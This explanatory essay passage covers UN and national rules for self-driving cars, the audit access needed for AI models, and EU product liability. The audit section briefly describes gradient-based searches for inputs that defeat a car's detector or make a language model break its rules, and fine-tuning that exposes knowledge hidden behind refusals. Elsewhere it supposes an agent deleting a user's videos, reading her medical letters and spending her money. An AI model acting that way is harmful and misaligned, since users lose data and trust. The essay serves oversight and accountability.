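The rules rely on the safety case more than on pass marks in fixed tests. One reason for this approach, given in the preamble to the EU's existing approval law for automated driving (EUR-Lex), is that the systems are so complex that manufacturers' documentation has to supplement performance requirements and tests. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) summarises the adopted rules, and *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the US law firm Sidley, describes the January draft in more detail.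 The table combines the two and adds how each part could help an owner.

| Part of the rules | What the manufacturer must do | How it could help an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Run a system for controlling risk over the car's whole life, with internal and external audits | Some assurance that the maker handles faults and updates carefully |
| Safety case | Argue, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk in its operating domain | Someone outside the company has examined the argument |
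| Testing | Combine simulation, test tracks and real roads, and show that the simulations are credible | Evidence about named situations, if testers included them |
| Monitoring | Watch how the cars perform in use and report safety-relevant events to the authorities | Regulators may find faults that tests missed |
| Data recording | Store safety-related data and protect it from tampering | A record of what the car did before a crash |

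Under the draft, authorities assess whether the test environments are suitable and may require demonstrations, audits or further tests. An authority could ask to see how the car responds to a child in reflective clothing at night, although Sidley's account gives no indication that it must.

The draft has no numerical limit on crashes. It requires that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that, when a collision is unavoidable, the car "shall aim to mitigate its severity". In the tunnel problem, an engineer could argue that hitting the wall is the less severe collision because the passenger has a seat belt and airbags. But the problem assumes a speed that would kill the passenger, and at that speed the rule doesn't settle what the car should do. Two approved cars could make different choices, and their owners would not know which choice their own car would make.

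The general standard is that the car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, proposed official guidance would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies this standard. The manufacturer may use data on real drivers, a model of a reference driver or a description of good behaviour, and none of these is presumed better than the others. This flexibility is reasonable because cars are built to drive in very different conditions. But companies can then calculate "as safe as a careful driver" in different ways, so an owner cannot use the phrase to compare their cars.

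The rules do less for the user directly. The draft requires the car to show immediately whether an attempt to switch on the system has succeeded. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security software company AUTOCRYPT, states that a car that may hand control back must first check that the user is ready. If he doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state. An owner can therefore know what the car must do if he has fallen asleep when it asks him to take over.

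Another text that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would let the owner see on the car's display when the system was switched on and off, with some restrictions on timestamps to protect privacy. This would help the owner show after a crash that the car was driving itself, but it would not help the owner predict the crash.

### When the UN rules take effect

Reports differ on when the rules enter into force because countries adopted matching rules under two agreements with different procedures. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a copy of the UN's news report, gives "roughly one month" from the vote in June. In The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a UN official expects January 2027.

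The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft regulation on 30 July 2026. Under the 1958 agreement, whose members include EU countries, Britain and Japan, it takes effect six months later, on about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the member states object. At least 13 of the 62 members would have to object, which is unlikely because the countries that took part in the June vote approved the regulation unanimously. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation from the date it takes effect, is not bound by it then.

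The 1998 agreement includes the United States, Canada and China. Under this agreement, the June vote established the rules immediately, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). But the vote does not bind any manufacturer. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process for adopting some or all of the text, or gives notice that it cannot. The rules therefore have no common date for when they start to apply to cars.

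GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records a meeting at which China's delegate said the country had based a more detailed national standard on the draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs, that standard is mandatory for new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and for all types from 1 July 2028. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the UN text into its own regulations. An American owner therefore cannot assume that an authority has examined their car's safety case just because the US government voted for the UN rules.

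Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so an owner in Portugal may be relying on an authority in Germany or Japan. At the January meeting, Switzerland asked whether certain competence requirements would also apply to authorities that only receive an approval. Britain's delegate replied that they would apply only to the authority that grants it. Relying on the granting authority avoids repeating the same work in dozens of countries, but a weak assessment in one country can put cars on the road in many others. The owner should find out which authority granted the approval.

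### Whether an approval survives an update

An approval is evidence about the version the authority assessed. UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates in countries that apply it, requires a manufacturer to assess whether an update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, to get the approval extended or renewed. Before the update is installed, the owner must be able to learn its purpose and which functions it changes.

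This procedure suits software with separate parts. If an update changes only the radio, the manufacturer can show that the brakes still run the same code. It can't do this for a retrained driving network. The authority relies on the manufacturer's assessment to decide how much to retest, so it could miss a side effect like the one that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses.

The UN rules on self-driving cars are still developing. Documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) leave system updates and the requirements for safety cases, among other subjects, for future work. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, called the rules a beginning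 "rather than the definitive validation" of the technology.

### National rules and what the public can read

California's 2026 rules also require a safety case from companies that want to deploy driverless vehicles there. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds national authorisation, licensing and monitoring to technical approval of the car. It requires the government to publish safety principles intended to make cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

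The British draft principles include predictable behaviour, which is close to what an owner wants but could mean two things. It could mean that people around the car can predict it because it signals, keeps a steady course and doesn't brake for no reason, all of which testers can measure on ordinary roads. It could also mean that the owner can predict what the car will do in a rare emergency, which is much harder. A car could be predictable in the first sense but far from predictable in the second.

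The British Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself when the government has not authorised it to. This offence addresses the false impressions IIHS found when it asked drivers about the name "Autopilot". It protects buyers from one dangerous mistake without requiring them to read a safety case.

The United States has no equivalent approval before sale, because manufacturers certify their own cars. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would have submitted to independent assessments and the agency would have published information about their operations. NHTSA has since withdrawn the proposal. In its July 2026 letter on emergency scenes, the agency told companies about a problem it had already observed, whereas AV STEP would have given the public some information before such problems appeared.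 The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand the agency's authority over self-driving cars.

The public can read the rules, recall notices and many crash reports, but seldom a complete safety case. Waymo has published a paper on how it builds its safety case, and Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, has published the framework of claims it uses. These documents show which questions each company thinks it must answer. Test results would show how well it answered them, but most are available only to the company and, where the law requires it, the authority.

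If a company has good reasons to keep its full safety case confidential, an authority could still publish a summary stating which version of the system it assessed, what conditions it tested, what failures it found and what doubts remained.

### Why auditors of AI models ask for more access

Auditors of language models often have only black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that this is too little for a thorough audit. An auditor with white-box access can run every black-box test and also use methods that need the weights.

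One such method is a guided search for failures. Suppose an auditor wants to find a small change to a five-megapixel image that stops a car's network from detecting a child. If she can see only the network's outputs, she has to change the pixels one at a time to learn which changes help, which takes about five million queries for a single step of the search. With the weights, she can use backpropagation to calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the result, for all the pixels at once, with roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Backpropagation also helps auditors search for wordings that make a language model break its rules, though less directly, because words cannot change by tiny amounts.

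Auditors can also retrain a copy of the model. A model that refuses to explain how to attack a bank may lack the knowledge, or may have it but have been trained to refuse. If a small amount of further training makes it explain the attack competently, the model probably had the knowledge already, and a user who got around the refusal could obtain it. Black-box tests that record only refusals would miss this knowledge.

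Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access, which includes the developer's documentation, training data and internal test results. Suppose an agent stops and asks in every one of 200 test scenarios. With this access, an auditor might find the same 200 scenarios in the training data, which she couldn't have discovered from the agent's answers. The test result would then be weak evidence of what the agent will do in a scenario it has not seen.

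Developers object that wider access could leak weights worth billions of dollars. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer can let auditors work on its premises, or run the auditors' analyses through an interface that never releases the weights. Legal agreements can add protection, as they do when accountants see a company's confidential records. These measures reduce the risk of a leak but leave the developer in control of the equipment, so the auditor still needs a way to check that she is examining the right model.

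Access alone does not make an audit conclusive. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that explanations calculated from a network's internals can mislead. An auditor who had every weight but never connected the model to a drive could also easily miss a failure that the user would find in an evening.

### Required audits and voluntary pledges

Few AI developers have had to undergo outside audits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but a developer can comply by disclosing that they had little involvement. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further and commits signatories to independent evaluations of the most capable models, with exceptions, but signing is voluntary.

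American states have since addressed audits directly, through Illinois' SB 315 and California's registry of auditors. A registry can help a customer check who an auditor is, which is useful because anyone can set up as an auditor in this field. It can't show what a developer let the auditor see. For that, a law would have to specify the auditor's access and preferably require the auditor to publish any restrictions the developer imposed.

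The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". NDTV Profit noted that the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment but no penalty under it.

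In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Evaluators who work inside a company can see models before release and follow changes between versions, which a yearly audit would miss. But they depend on the company for access and may hesitate to publish something that would end it. A pledge would be more useful to the public if it stated who chooses the evaluators, what they can examine, and whether they can publish without permission.

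These audits mostly concern severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That is a sensible priority for governments, but an agent could pass every such test and still delete its user's videos.

### When nobody could check in advance

If a system causes harm that nobody predicted, the injured person may be able to claim compensation. It is hard to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, because the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes this easier for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Products sold before then generally remain under the 1985 rules.

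The new directive treats software as a product, so it covers agents as well as cars. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. She could ask for the agent's logs, and the car's owner for the recorded driving data.

Courts must also presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

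These rules would help most when the failure is obvious. A car that drives into a parked lorry on a clear day has probably malfunctioned. In the tunnel, neither choice would be an obvious malfunction, and the car might do exactly what its designers intended. The court would have to decide whether that was as safe as the public is entitled to expect, so the owner or the child's family might still face a long argument over what the car should have done.

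The directive covers the agent's user if her data is destroyed or corrupted, provided she doesn't use that data for professional purposes. Her family videos could qualify, but not if she can restore them free of charge from another copy. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so if the agent spent €500 on unnecessary storage, she would have to rely on contract law or her card company. If the agent read her medical letters but did no other damage, the directive wouldn't apply either, although data-protection law might.

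Manufacturers can also remain liable for defects that arise after sale from software they control, including updates, even if the car was safe when it left the factory. The claimant still needs to show which version was running and what it did, so both users have a reason to keep records before anything goes wrong. The car's owner can save the notices that come with each update. The agent's user can keep her list of files somewhere the agent can't reach, so that she can show a court what was on the drive the night before.
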